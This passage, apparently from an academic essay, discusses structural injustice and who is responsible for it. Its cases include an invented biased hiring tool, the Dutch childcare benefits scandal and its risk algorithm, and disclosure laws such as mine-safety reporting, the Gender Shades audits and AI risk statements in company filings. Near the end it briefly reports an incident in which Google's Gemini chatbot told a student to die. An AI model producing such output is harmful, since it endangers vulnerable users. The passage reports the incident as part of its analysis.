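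Martha Nussbaum objected to this in her foreword to Young's book, arguing that someone who has a responsibility to act and lets the time for acting pass is guilty of having failed. Barry and Ferracioli make a similar objection and add that the forward-looking view creates a bad incentive, since a company that expects no blame for past inaction loses little by waiting. The view can also be unfair. If one country has wasted its money on its army and cannot afford to improve working conditions, a more prudent country would have to pay a larger share simply because it can.

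Nussbaum's objection is convincing, and Young's model can accommodate it. The brand in 2030 is to blame for doing nothing for three years when it had the money and knew the danger, though still not for creating the sweatshop system. That blame can justify asking it to pay more than a company that acted at once. The change brings Young closer to the liability model, as Barry and Ferracioli say, but only for people who have neglected a responsibility they already had.

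It is harder to apply to the shopper because she may choose which injustices to work on. If she did nothing about shirts for three years, that proves little, since she may have spent the time campaigning for cheaper housing. Someone who had time and money to spare but did nothing about any injustice for decades would not have that defence.

Jude Browne reaches a related conclusion in her chapter in Browne and McKeown. She reads Young strictly, so that an injustice is structural only if nobody can trace it to a particular agent, and she argues that a structural injustice can become fault-based, for example when new evidence emerges. If nobody could have known that a dye was making workers ill, the illness may have been no one's fault. After a study identifies the dye as the cause, a company that keeps ordering it can no longer say it couldn't have known.

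### Responsibility through roles

Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, gives a more specific answer to the shopper who doesn't know where to begin. Zheng's "Role-Ideal Model" holds that people are responsible for structural injustice through their social roles, such as parent, colleague, employer or citizen. Structures work through the people who fill these roles, and those people can broaden the expectations that already come with them. A teacher can rethink what good teaching involves and challenge prejudice in her own classroom. A purchasing manager at a university can treat factory safety as part of getting a good deal on sweatshirts.

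Assigning responsibility by role is better than telling everyone to join a movement. People can tell from their role where they have influence, whom they can work with and what they already know how to do. Failure is also easier to judge, because a purchasing manager's colleagues know roughly what a conscientious one could have done.

But the structure also helps define the roles. If a company pays its purchasing managers to find the lowest price, the one who pushes hardest for safety may be the first to lose her job, and her successor may learn not to push as hard. Zheng expects that many small efforts will either change a structure gradually or prepare for a sharper break. That seems most likely where people in the same role can protect one another, such as through a union or a professional body.

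### Those who could have changed things

Young often describes structural injustice as if everyone involved were more or less trapped, but McKeown argues that powerful agents usually have more "elbow room". She says structures attach penalties to some choices but do not determine what anyone does. A landlord can charge less than the market rate and remain a landlord, whereas a tenant who complains may get a bad reference and have nowhere to live.

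This is why McKeown separates pure, avoidable and deliberate structural injustice. For the pure kind, she accepts Young's view that people share a responsibility to act without deserving blame. For the other two, she holds powerful agents morally responsible.

McKeown moves Young's examples out of the pure category. She calls housing deprivation avoidable because researchers have documented it thoroughly and governments have remedies, such as legal aid. In American housing courts, about 90% of landlords have lawyers, compared with about 10% of tenants. Barry and Ferracioli agree that much of Sandy's trouble stems from political leaders' decisions about how much to spend on social housing and whether investors may leave flats empty.

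McKeown argues that multinational clothing companies deliberately sustain sweatshops, keeping labour cheap by lobbying, writing weak standards for their own industry and manipulating consumers. One objection is that no company controls the outcome, which also depends on governments, rivals and workers. McKeown answers that trying to preserve an injustice can deserve blame even when the attempt fails.

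She doubts there are any pure cases. Climate change is her best candidate, because she thinks stopping it may require a different economic system. But even there, she says states and companies could do much more than they have done.

The weak point in this typology is the idea of being *able* to remedy an injustice. A small factory owner could physically double wages, but she might be bankrupt within a year. If that counts as ability, almost every injustice is avoidable and almost everyone is to blame. If it doesn't, large companies will say that competition leaves them no choice either. Applying McKeown's categories requires some view of how much an agent should have to give up, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Still, on any sensible view, a brand is able to provide fire exits if it could pay for them with a small part of its profits.

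The Rana Plaza disaster shows why we need to address social structures separately from individual fault. In 2013, deep cracks appeared in an eight-storey building outside Dhaka where workers made clothes for international brands. The next morning, according to a newspaper account that Wolff quotes, workers begged not to go in, but managers insisted. The building collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Under the liability model, the managers are obvious people to blame. But punishing them would not change what brands pay or how fast they want their orders, so managers in another cracked building would face the same deadlines.

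### An accurate hiring tool

Several philosophers have applied Young's ideas to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022), Ting-An Lin and Po-Hsuan Cameron Chen use health care as their main example and argue that AI bias is a structural injustice when a system interacts with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities. They say that everyone who takes part in the unjust structure shares a responsibility to help reform it, and they recommend different steps for people in different positions.

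In an invented example, a vendor sells software that predicts which applicants will still be in the job after two years. It learned from past employees' records that people with long commutes leave sooner, which is true, so it gives them lower scores. Poorer applicants in this city tend to live far from the jobs because they can't afford to live nearby. Sixty of every 100 applicants who live close to work get an interview, compared with 30 of every 100 who live far away, so someone with Sandy's bus journey would probably not get one.

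Suppose the vendor could stop using commute distance, and that this would raise the second figure from 30 to 45 at the cost of slightly worse predictions. The remaining gap of 15 comes from other things that long commutes and low incomes have done to people's work records, such as jobs they left when childcare fell through. The vendor can remove half of the original gap by changing its product. The other half depends mostly on housing, transport and childcare. (Real causes rarely divide so neatly.)

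The two models ask different things of the people involved:

| | When the liability model would find fault | What the social connection model asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer** | She hides or ignores a test that reveals the gap | Measure such gaps and press, with colleagues, for routine testing |
| **Vendor** | It learns of the gap and sells the tool without telling buyers | Agree on common tests with rivals and support rules that bind them all |
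| **Buyer** | It keeps using the tool after evidence of unfair rejections | Join other employers in demanding tests, and fit shifts to bus times |
| **Regulator** | It fails to enforce a rule that already exists | Write rules for the whole market and work with housing and transport agencies |
| **Citizen** | Usually never | Support cheaper homes near jobs and better buses |

Under Zheng's model, the entries in the last column would become parts of people's jobs. To do their jobs well, the engineer would also ask whom the prediction target excludes, and the buyer's head of recruitment would also look at who never reaches an interview. On McKeown's typology, the vendor's responsibility depends on what it knew and could do. If it could foresee the gap and afford to drop commute distance, the first 15 points are avoidable and it is to blame for leaving them. If it also lobbied against compulsory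 testing to protect its sales, it moves into the deliberate category.

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that the usual mathematical measures of fairness leave out structural injustice because they draw on theories about how to distribute goods. The hiring tool could give two groups equal interview rates while applicants in the outer suburbs still had no practical way to reach the job. So the engineer shouldn't stop once the tool passes a fairness test. It would be unreasonable to expect her to improve the bus service, but she should report what she learns from the tool about commuting to someone who can use the information.

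Johannes Himmelreich and Désirée Lim (2022), in *AI and Structural Injustice*, conclude that every individual and organisation has some responsibility to address structural injustice in future, even those who can't be held responsible for its existence. This is faithful to Young, but applying it to this case also requires her four considerations. The vendor has more power than any citizen and profits from every sale, so its share of the responsibility should be much larger. Rejected applicants have the strongest interest in change, but they may not know that software screened them. They can hardly organise until they know, which is a good reason to make the buyer tell them.

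### Excuses and scapegoats

Talk of structures can help a company hide its own faults. The vendor could say that its tool merely reflects an unequal city, that society must do better, and that singling out one firm would be simplistic. All of this might be true of the second 15 points and still be a way to avoid responsibility for the first 15. Wolff describes a common double standard, "Structure for me, agency for you", in which people blame their own misfortunes on circumstances and other people's misfortunes on those people's choices. A vendor applies much the same double standard when it blames society for its tool's results but blames a careless customer for its bad reviews.

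Wolff also warns that appeals to structure can be intellectually lazy and can lead to despair if people come to think that only a new society will help. A good defence against both is to make the claim specific. Someone who says that a harm is structural should be able to name the rule or incentive that produces it and say who could change it. If a single firm could change it quickly, calling the harm "structural" adds nothing useful.

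Blaming individuals has the opposite fault. The vendor might dismiss the engineer who chose commute distance and announce that it has dealt with the problem. If the vendor still rewards the team only for accurate predictions, her replacement may well find another measure that tracks distance, such as a postcode or the applicant's last school. A fine on the vendor would work better than a dismissal, because a firm can change its own incentives. But a rival could keep selling a similar tool until the rule covered that rival too.

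An agent can also have both liability and shared responsibility. Suppose the vendor tested its tool last year, found the gap and kept the result secret. It then owes the applicants it wronged a fresh look at their applications, and perhaps compensation. It also keeps its forward-looking share of the work on common standards, and its silence is a reason to make that share larger. The employers who bought the tool in good faith are not at fault for the secret, but now that they know about it, they should reconsider the people they turned away, who need work now and can't wait for the city to build cheaper flats.

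## What further analysis is needed, and how is it done?

People who accept responsibility for a harmful structure still have to find out which part to change. Structural explanation, incentive analysis, system safety and the analysis of power can all help. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, is a good test case because it involved both an algorithm and a harsh law, and because two parliamentary inquiries have examined it.

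### What happened to the Dutch parents?

The Dutch government introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. It covers up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income families and a third for well-off ones. As Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains, the tax authority pays the money in advance and works out later how much each family should have received. Parents had to estimate their own income, so they bore the financial risk, as the politician Michiel van Nispen (2024) said when presenting the second inquiry's findings.

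Under the "all-or-nothing" approach, the authority could reclaim all the benefits a parent had received and stop future payments over a small mistake, such as forgetting to sign a childcare contract or paying part of her own share late. The law had no hardship clause that would have let officials make exceptions.

Suppose a low-income family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays €11,520 and the mother should pay €480, but she pays only €400. A proportionate rule would cover 96% of the €11,920 that the centre received, so she would owe the state about €77. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she owes the full €11,520. A well-off family that made the same mistake would owe about €4,000, because it had received a smaller subsidy.

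Officials could also label a parent a fraudster, however small her error. If she had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000, they assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. That meant she could not repay in instalments. Some families went bankrupt or lost their homes.

In 2013, the authority introduced a "risk classification model", an algorithm that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. It gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. When it selected a parent, her payments stopped, and an official reviewed her file but could not see the reasons for her score. The authority also had to show that its new methods recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover their cost.

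Officials had early warnings. *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), the first inquiry's report, records that in August 2013 civil servants at the social affairs ministry called full repayment a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. In a later House debate, a member complained that people had not taken such warnings seriously, including the internal Palmen memo.

The Council of State, the court that hears appeals against government decisions, also upheld the all-or-nothing approach from 2011 until October 2019. According to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*, the Council later said it regretted not changing course sooner. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and by June of that year 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

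Writers disagree about how much the algorithm mattered. Dobbe (2022) says in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems "played a central role", while Amnesty calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal. Amnesty's description fits the dates better, since the Council of State was already upholding full repayment two years before the model existed. The 2020 inquiry can't settle this because its remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality.

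The members of that inquiry set out to learn who knew what, and when, but ended up criticising the legislature, the administration and the courts (Brenninkmeijer, 2021).

### Structural explanation

A *structural explanation* explains an outcome by the positions people hold and the constraints they face, not by their particular motives. The analyst begins by contrasting what happened with what might have happened instead.

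Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give her fifty students one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A rather than another student because she wrote the best paper. But the teacher's quota explains why only one student gets an A rather than ten. Even if ten students wrote superb papers, nine of them would get a lower grade.

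The Dutch case raises at least three such questions:

- Why did officials investigate this mother rather than her neighbour? Her risk score is a large part of the answer, and her nationality may have raised it.
- Why did she owe €11,520 rather than €77? The answer is the all-or-nothing approach and the courts' support for it.
- Why did this continue until 2019 rather than stop in 2013? The answer lies in how ministries, parliament and the courts dealt with warnings.

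A fairer algorithm would change the answer to only the first question. Someone who asked simply "What caused the scandal?" could easily miss this.

The next step is to identify the positions people occupy and what each position allows them to do. A parent had to take an advance, predict her income and account for every payment, often without learning what was wrong with her file. A poorer parent received a larger advance, so the same mistake left her owing more, and she had less money to repay it. This would have happened to anyone in that position, whatever officials thought of the poor. Together with the use of nationality in the scores, this difference helps explain why the scandal fell hardest on low-income families and people with immigrant backgrounds.

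Motives can still matter. Somebody decided to treat nationality as a sign of risk, and Amnesty International takes this as evidence of a belief that people of some nationalities are more likely to commit fraud. A structural explanation is compatible with that, but it also implies that removing the prejudice would not have reduced any parent's bill.

Smart and Kasirzadeh show how to do the same with an invented hiring algorithm that favours men for executive jobs. The algorithm takes 0.1 points off a candidate's score for each year of a long career gap. In the example, 40% of the women have gaps, which average 2.5 years and often fall in the years when people have children. Only 10% of the men have gaps, which average one year. If every gap is long enough to count, women lose 0.10 points on average (0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1) and men lose 0.01. A standard technical explanation would be that experience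 drives the scores, while a structural one would also cover why the women have less continuous experience.

The proposed remedies include limiting the weight given to continuous experience, adding successful executives with career gaps to the training data, and having a person review candidates whom the algorithm marks down for gaps. These are sensible ways to improve hiring, but none of them would change who looks after children. A structural explanation can lead to a technical remedy, but whether that remedy is enough depends on which contrast the analyst wanted to explain.

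Technical work is most useful for finding out what drove a score. Dutch officials could not do this for the parents they investigated. Ethics helps analysts choose which alternative outcome to compare with the actual one. An analyst who asks why a parent owed €11,520 *rather than €77* has already judged €77 to be a reasonable comparison, and should be ready to defend that judgment.

### Incentives and rules

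The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. In her approach to institutions, the analyst first lists the people involved and what each of them can do, knows, and stands to gain or lose. The analyst then identifies the rules that create these conditions, changes one rule at a time on paper, and works out who would behave differently.

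For the Dutch case, a simple version of the list might look like this:

| Person | Main options | What they knew | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parent** | Repay, send more evidence or appeal | Often not what she had done wrong | Her benefits and perhaps her home |
| **Reviewing official** | Clear her, ask for evidence or label her a fraudster | A high score without reasons | Time, with many files to review |
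| **Head of the fraud programme** | Pursue serious fraud or any error | How much money came in | The programme's ability to cover its costs |
| **Judge** | Uphold full repayment or reject it | Earlier rulings, and sometimes an incomplete file | Consistency with those rulings |
| **Minister** | Change the law or leave it alone | Incomplete reports | A reputation for being tough on fraud |

The last column is partly guesswork, because nobody can directly observe what a judge or minister cares about. The programme's need to cover its costs, which Amnesty calls a "perverse incentive", is better supported by evidence. But that incentive applied to the organisation, and doesn't show that any individual official gained by accusing parents.

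Some arithmetic shows how the incentive and the repayment rule worked together. Suppose that checking a file costs €500. Under the all-or-nothing approach, catching the mother who underpaid by €80 brings in €11,520, as much as catching someone who invented a child. The programme therefore has no financial reason to tell honest mistakes from fraud. With proportionate repayment, the mother's file brings in only €77, which is €423 less than the check costs. The programme would then have a financial reason to look for serious fraud, and to buy an algorithm that could recognise it.

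This makes it possible to compare several changes:

- **Removing nationality from the algorithm** would end one form of discrimination. Parents whom the algorithm still selected would face the same bills.
- **Dropping the cost target** would give the programme less reason to hunt for small errors, but officials who found one could still demand full repayment.
- **Making repayment proportionate** would shrink the bills and also weaken the reason to pursue small errors.
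- **Paying childcare centres directly** would leave parents with no advance to repay. Officials worked on this idea and then dropped it, according to the House of Representatives of the States General. It would move the risk to the centres, some of which officials already suspected of fraud.

On this analysis, proportionate repayment looks like the best single change to the existing scheme. This conclusion depends on the payoffs being roughly right. If officials had pursued small errors mainly because politicians wanted to see many fraud cases, the change would have reduced repayment bills but not the number of accusations.

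Engineers can measure how often the algorithm selects honest parents. How many honest parents the government may investigate to catch one fraudster is an ethical question. The Dutch authorities answered it in practice when they investigated whole groups of parents under an "80/20" approach, which accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding people who had no means of redress.

### System safety

*System safety* is a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the way people, machines and organisations interact. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, argues that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. Dobbe's chapter applies her work to AI.

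She may be right, because better detection can do more harm when the rule being enforced is cruel. Suppose the Dutch algorithm had selected every application with an error and no others. The mother who underpaid by €80 would still have lost €11,520, and similar parents whom the real algorithm missed would have lost everything too.

The analyst first defines the *loss* to prevent, such as an honest family losing its home over a benefits claim. This is an ethical choice, since an office that counted only money lost to fraud as a loss would design a very different system. The analyst then identifies the *hazard*, a condition that leads to the loss if circumstances are bad enough. In this example, the hazard is that officials demand more than a family can pay before anyone has established what the family did wrong.

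The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what and how each party learns about the results. In the Netherlands, parliament and ministers set the rules, the tax authority controlled the payments, and courts could overrule it. They should have learned about the results through objections, appeals and complaints. But the authority refused to explain its decisions to parents, judges accepted its approach, and members of parliament often received answers that were late, incomplete or wrong.

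According to Dobbe, anyone controlling a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a correct understanding of the process. The tax authority had plenty of power to act, but officials often treated an administrative error as evidence of fraud, and nobody designed the system to account for its effects on families.

With the diagram finished, the analyst looks for four types of unsafe control:

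- **A harmful action.** Officials labelled parents as fraudsters over minor errors.
- **A missing action.** They did not tell parents what evidence was missing.
- **An action at the wrong time.** They stopped payments before they had reviewed the file.
- **An action that went on too long.** They were still demanding full repayment six years after the 2013 warning.

The last step is to ask why each action seemed reasonable at the time. Officials had to handle thousands of requests for instalment plans, and the €3,000 threshold let them decide quickly. Judges were following their own court's rulings. Politicians were demanding action against fraud. Without this step, an investigator who knows the outcome may conclude that everyone was foolish or cruel, and recommend replacing them.

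The analysis should end with limits on what the system may do. For example, officials might not be allowed to stop a payment until they have told the parent what is wrong and considered her reply. Leveson also suggests three principles for designing systems that people and software control together. They apply fairly well to a benefits office, and engineers could build all three into its software. First, the system should have more than one route to a safe outcome, so a parent could ask a second official to look at her case. Second, control should be gradual, so officials could reduce a payment before stopping it. Third, people should be able to notice and undo mistakes before the damage is permanent, so the authority could wait for an appeal to finish before collecting the money.

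Leveson's motto that "blame is the enemy of safety" is not meant to excuse the people in charge, though it may sound that way. Dobbe argues that system safety has helped organisations assign responsibility more effectively, especially those with what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls a "just culture". Staff in these organisations have less reason to hide problems because they know in advance how managers will judge a mistake, they can appeal, and the process is separate from their performance reviews.

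This seems right for an official who makes an honest error and reports it, but it is less convincing for people who withheld information. The 2020 inquiry found that people in government had supplied incomplete or late information to achieve a particular legal or political outcome. A just culture should allow blame in such cases.

Dobbe is also too optimistic when he says that analysts would "naturally" have identified the danger if their model had included its effects on people. Civil servants identified it in August 2013, but full repayment continued.

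### Warnings that nobody has to act on

Other organisations have also ignored accurate warnings. *Unsafe at any AUC* draws six lessons from past disasters: organisations underestimate risk, reward the wrong things, rush constantly, suppress bad news, assume safe parts make a safe whole, and push responsibility onto people with little control.

Two of the cases resemble the Dutch one. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in cold weather was dangerous, but managers at NASA and its contractor were under pressure to go ahead. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates could badly hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

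In both cases, people had been free to raise the problem but had no assurance that raising it would change the decision. Appointing an official critic may not help. In experiments on teams, a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the disagreement was only an exercise.

A better idea is to agree beforehand on what a warning will trigger. Engineers who keep large internet services running often have an "error budget", which is the amount of failure managers have agreed to accept. If a service fails more than that, the company delays new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but they have to justify doing so afterwards. The rule works because managers commit to it before they know which launch it will delay.

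The tax authority could have promised to suspend collections if more than, say, 5% of its fraud findings were wrong. It would have needed a measure that didn't depend on the courts, since judges were upholding full repayment. Independent reviewers could have re-examined 200 findings chosen at random. If one in five of all the authority's findings was wrong, the reviewers would probably have found between 30 and 50 mistakes, far more than the 10 expected at a 5% error rate. The sampling is technical work, but choosing 5% rather than 1% or 10% is a judgement about how much injustice to tolerate.

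Studying only disasters leaves out organisations that had the same preconditions but avoided one. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes these preconditions as widespread in the information technology sector, where many companies rush their work without causing any deaths. Investigators can therefore use the six lessons to decide where to look, but can't use them to predict which organisation will fail. The paper is also rightly cautious about remedies, treating the common belief that documenting AI systems makes them safer as an empirical claim that still needs testing.

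### Who gains, and who gets heard?

Wolff suggests that harmful practices tend to last when they hurt only people without influence. To check for this, an analyst can ask who gains from the current arrangement, who can block change, and whose complaints lead to action.

Dutch politicians gained from appearing tough on fraud, and the fraud programme gained from the money it recovered. The parents paid for both.

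Several groups could delay change, and each had a reason to leave it to someone else. The finance ministry ran the scheme, while the social affairs ministry was responsible for the policy behind it. Officials and ministers told the inquiry that they feared lawsuits, compensation claims and bad publicity, and that the courts had approved their methods.

The parents had little influence. They often couldn't learn what they had done wrong, so they struggled even to explain their complaint, and those without Dutch nationality could not vote in national elections. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the people affected by an AI system have different interests and unequal political power, and recommend treating dissent as useful feedback that the system's design may be wrong. A parent could give that feedback only if she was told that an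 algorithm had selected her.

The history of the warnings gives some support to an explanation based on power. Civil servants objected in 2013, four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could get people into serious financial trouble, and the National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. Full repayment ended only in 2019, after the scandal had become national news. We would expect this delay if officials respond more to embarrassment than to evidence, but also if a large bureaucracy learns slowly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could check whether complaints from people with influence got results more often than complaints of similar quality from people without it.

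Replacing leaders may also leave the distribution of power largely unchanged. The Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021) records a debate days after the cabinet resigned, in which one speaker warned that replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem.

Analysts also have power. Dobbe admits that system safety methods "will always redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", because somebody has to decide what counts as a loss and who appears in the diagram. He wants vulnerable people to take part in those decisions. In the Dutch case, a few parents could probably have easily told the designers that families can't repay a year's benefits at once.

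### Can an analyst identify an institution's logic?

Sociologists use the term *institutional logic* for the beliefs and practices that make some reasons seem better than others in a particular part of society. Profit is a good reason in a market, for instance, while a professional might appeal to expertise and a state official to the public good. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, turn this idea into a method for studying how organisations decide which values to build into AI systems. It has five steps:

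1. Identify the logics behind the organisation's decisions. Analysts can compare those decisions with standard descriptions of each logic, count telling phrases in documents ("value for money" suggests a market logic), or interview people.
2. Determine whether a second logic really guides decisions or is only talk. A real one should last, affect core practices and come with a way to settle conflicts.
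3. Ask how the AI system might spread its makers' logic to the field that uses it, such as education, and whether anything protects that field.
4. Examine how the organisation responds to outside pressure.
5. Match each logic to the risks it usually brings, and then check which harms the particular arrangement makes likely or prevents.

The method's main strength is that it examines who chose an AI system's values and why, whereas most alignment research examines whether the system follows them. Step 2 could also help detect ethics washing.

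Sarkar and Faik try the method on an invented university that buys an AI tutor from an outside company. They conclude that the academics on the oversight committee could protect teaching standards, but that graduate students' jobs and their rights over their data would remain at risk. This is plausible, but a reader could reach the same conclusion without the method, because in the story the university's internal plans mention savings on graduate labour and the students have already protested about both issues.

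The example also exposes a problem with step 2. Sarkar and Faik conclude that professional standards really do guide the university, alongside market aims. They cite the company's long contract as evidence that this will last, and the market pressure behind the purchase as evidence that the two logics affect core practices. Both facts would also be true of a university that cared only about money. If the method can't tell these two universities apart, it can't yet do what step 2 requires.

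Nobody has validated the method yet. Sarkar and Faik describe their example as purely illustrative and call for a real case study. A good test would have two teams analyse the same organisation separately and compare the logics they identified. The teams should also predict which harms would follow before the system went into use. The Dutch tax authority would be an interesting subject, since it had to justify its fraud programme both as a protection of public money and as a source of income. But because the outcome is already well known, the case could test only whether the teams agreed, not whether they could predict harms.

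### Could a structural account be wrong?

Some structural explanations are vague. Haslanger's explanation of why women earn less than men, as Smart and Kasirzadeh summarise it, is that women belong to a self-reinforcing economic structure that disadvantages them through institutions, norms and power. This may well be true, but it gives a government little idea of what to change. The explanation of the hiring algorithm is much better because it identifies a penalty for career gaps and who has those gaps. It also implies that removing the penalty would raise women's average score by 0.10 and men's by 0.01.

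A related complaint is that nobody can test these accounts, because people can find a structure behind any outcome. To answer it, an analyst should name a mechanism, a contrast and an intervention whose failure would count against the account. For the Dutch scandal, one such account might go like this:

- **Mechanism.** Officials demanded a full year's benefits or more over small errors, and families could not pay.
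- **Contrast.** Many parents with small errors fell into serious debt, rather than repaying small amounts.
- **Intervention.** Make repayment proportionate and leave the algorithm as it is. If parents with small errors still fall into serious debt about as often, the account is wrong.

A rival explanation is that the algorithm caused most of the damage. If so, switching it off while keeping full repayment would prevent most of the debt. Evidence on this point could decide between the two explanations. The court rulings from 2011 already show that parents could face full repayment without the algorithm, but not how many more parents the algorithm exposed to that risk.

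Researchers can rarely test the effect of one change on its own. The Dutch government decided to adopt proportionate repayment at about the same time as the courts changed course and the first victims were seeking compensation, so comparing families before and after 2019 could not isolate the effect of any one change. Researchers can sometimes do better by comparing places that adopted a rule at different times. They can also check a mechanism in a simple model, as Zhang and Hosoi did for lending, but a model can only show what would happen if its assumptions were true. Some structural claims will stay uncertain for years, as will many claims about individual motives, which people tend to accept on much weaker evidence.

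Structural accounts may also make people passive, much as Wolff warned that they can lead to despair. Psychologists would have to study whether they do, and the answer probably depends on how specific the account is. Nobody can act on "the system failed these parents", but a member of parliament could learn from a specific account that the law needed a hardship clause, and a manager could learn that officials should give their reasons before stopping a payment.

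The analysis would also show judges that they had more power than they used. In October 2019, the Council of State stopped supporting full repayment without waiting for parliament to pass a new law, and could have done so years earlier.

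## Do changes to rules and institutions reduce such harms?

Anyone who criticizes technical safety and ethics because some harm remains should judge new rules by the same standard. The standard is how much less harm occurred than would have occurred without the rule. Few studies can measure this, and one of the best is about mines.

### Safety records in financial reports

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. One of the state's senators responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. It requires mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, to include serious safety violations, proposed penalties and deaths in their financial reports. They must also file a notice within four business days whenever an inspector finds an imminent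 danger.

The inspectors' findings had been on a government website since 2000, so the law changed only where people would come across them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used this to measure the effect of publicity alone. They compared mines belonging to 151 SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners did not have to file. They subtracted the change in one group after the law from the change in the other, to cancel out anything that affected all mines equally.

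Relative to the other mines, violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. The study counted only injuries that killed a miner, permanently disabled one, or kept one off work for at least a week. The covered mines averaged 1.45 of these per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time miners work in a year. A 13% cut therefore prevents about one serious injury a year for every 530 miners.

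Christensen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Inspectors might have started recording serious violations as minor ones to spare companies the publicity, but minor violations fell too. Public anger after the disaster might have affected SEC-registered companies more than private ones, but the two groups had responded similarly to a 2006 law that covered every mine and was passed after another mining disaster. The registered companies also did not start selling more of their most dangerous mines to private owners. Nobody assigned mines to owners at random, so some doubt remains, but the result is credible.

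The improvement came with a 7.1% fall in coal mined per hour of work, relative to the other mines. Christensen and colleagues estimate that this fall raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

Publicity seems to have worked partly because investors reacted to it. Share prices fell an average of 0.41% in the two days after a danger notice, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after a notice as when the danger order appeared only on the government website. Executives may also have been ashamed to sign reports that listed their own violations.

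### Naming companies whose software fails

Publicity has also changed AI products. In 2018, the Gender Shades audit reported that face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women much more often than that of lighter-skinned men. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, 15 months after the original measurements. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the error rates for the worst-served and best-served groups.

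| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |

Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, had gaps of 31.4 and 22.5 points in August 2018. Nobody had measured their software in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start, which makes this comparison weaker than the one between mines. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, so the audit probably had some effect.

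The audit took place under favourable conditions. The auditors could test the software by using it as a customer would. They named rival companies together, so each had reason to fear looking worse than the others. Fixing the problem also made the products more accurate overall, an improvement no company had reason to resist.

The success was narrow, though. In 2019, a US government test of 189 face-matching algorithms found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A more accurate system can also make police surveillance more effective, which people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may not want. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or paused sales of face recognition to the police in June 2020, after mass protests against racism. The audit had helped make the technology controversial, but it took a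 political movement to change who could buy it.

### What investors don't need to know

The mine law worked through financial reports, and such reports might also reduce harm from AI. SEC-registered companies must tell investors about their *material* risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether these warnings cover the harms that AI systems actually cause.

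The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They then sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. An incident counted as "covered" if the company had warned of that type of risk before the incident and still did so in its next filing. It counted as "missed" if the company had warned of that type neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

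Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the type of risk behind one of two incidents in November 2024 and missed the other. In the first, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already warned of. In the second, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in any filing before or after the incident.

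Filings existed both before and after 1,901 of the incidents. Half of these (950) were missed and 845 were covered. In another 99 cases the company added the risk afterwards, and in seven it dropped a warning it had given before. The results varied greatly with the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Risk type disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors, false answers and security flaws | 796 | 67% |
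| Social system harms, such as damage to public information, disinformation and concentrated power | 169 | 2% |

Alphabet had previously disclosed the risk type for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms, so differences in how much companies disclose don't fully explain the gap. The gap has also persisted over time. Companies missed 61% of system failures in 2016–19 and only 19% in 2024–26, but they have missed 96% of social system harms since the start of 2024.

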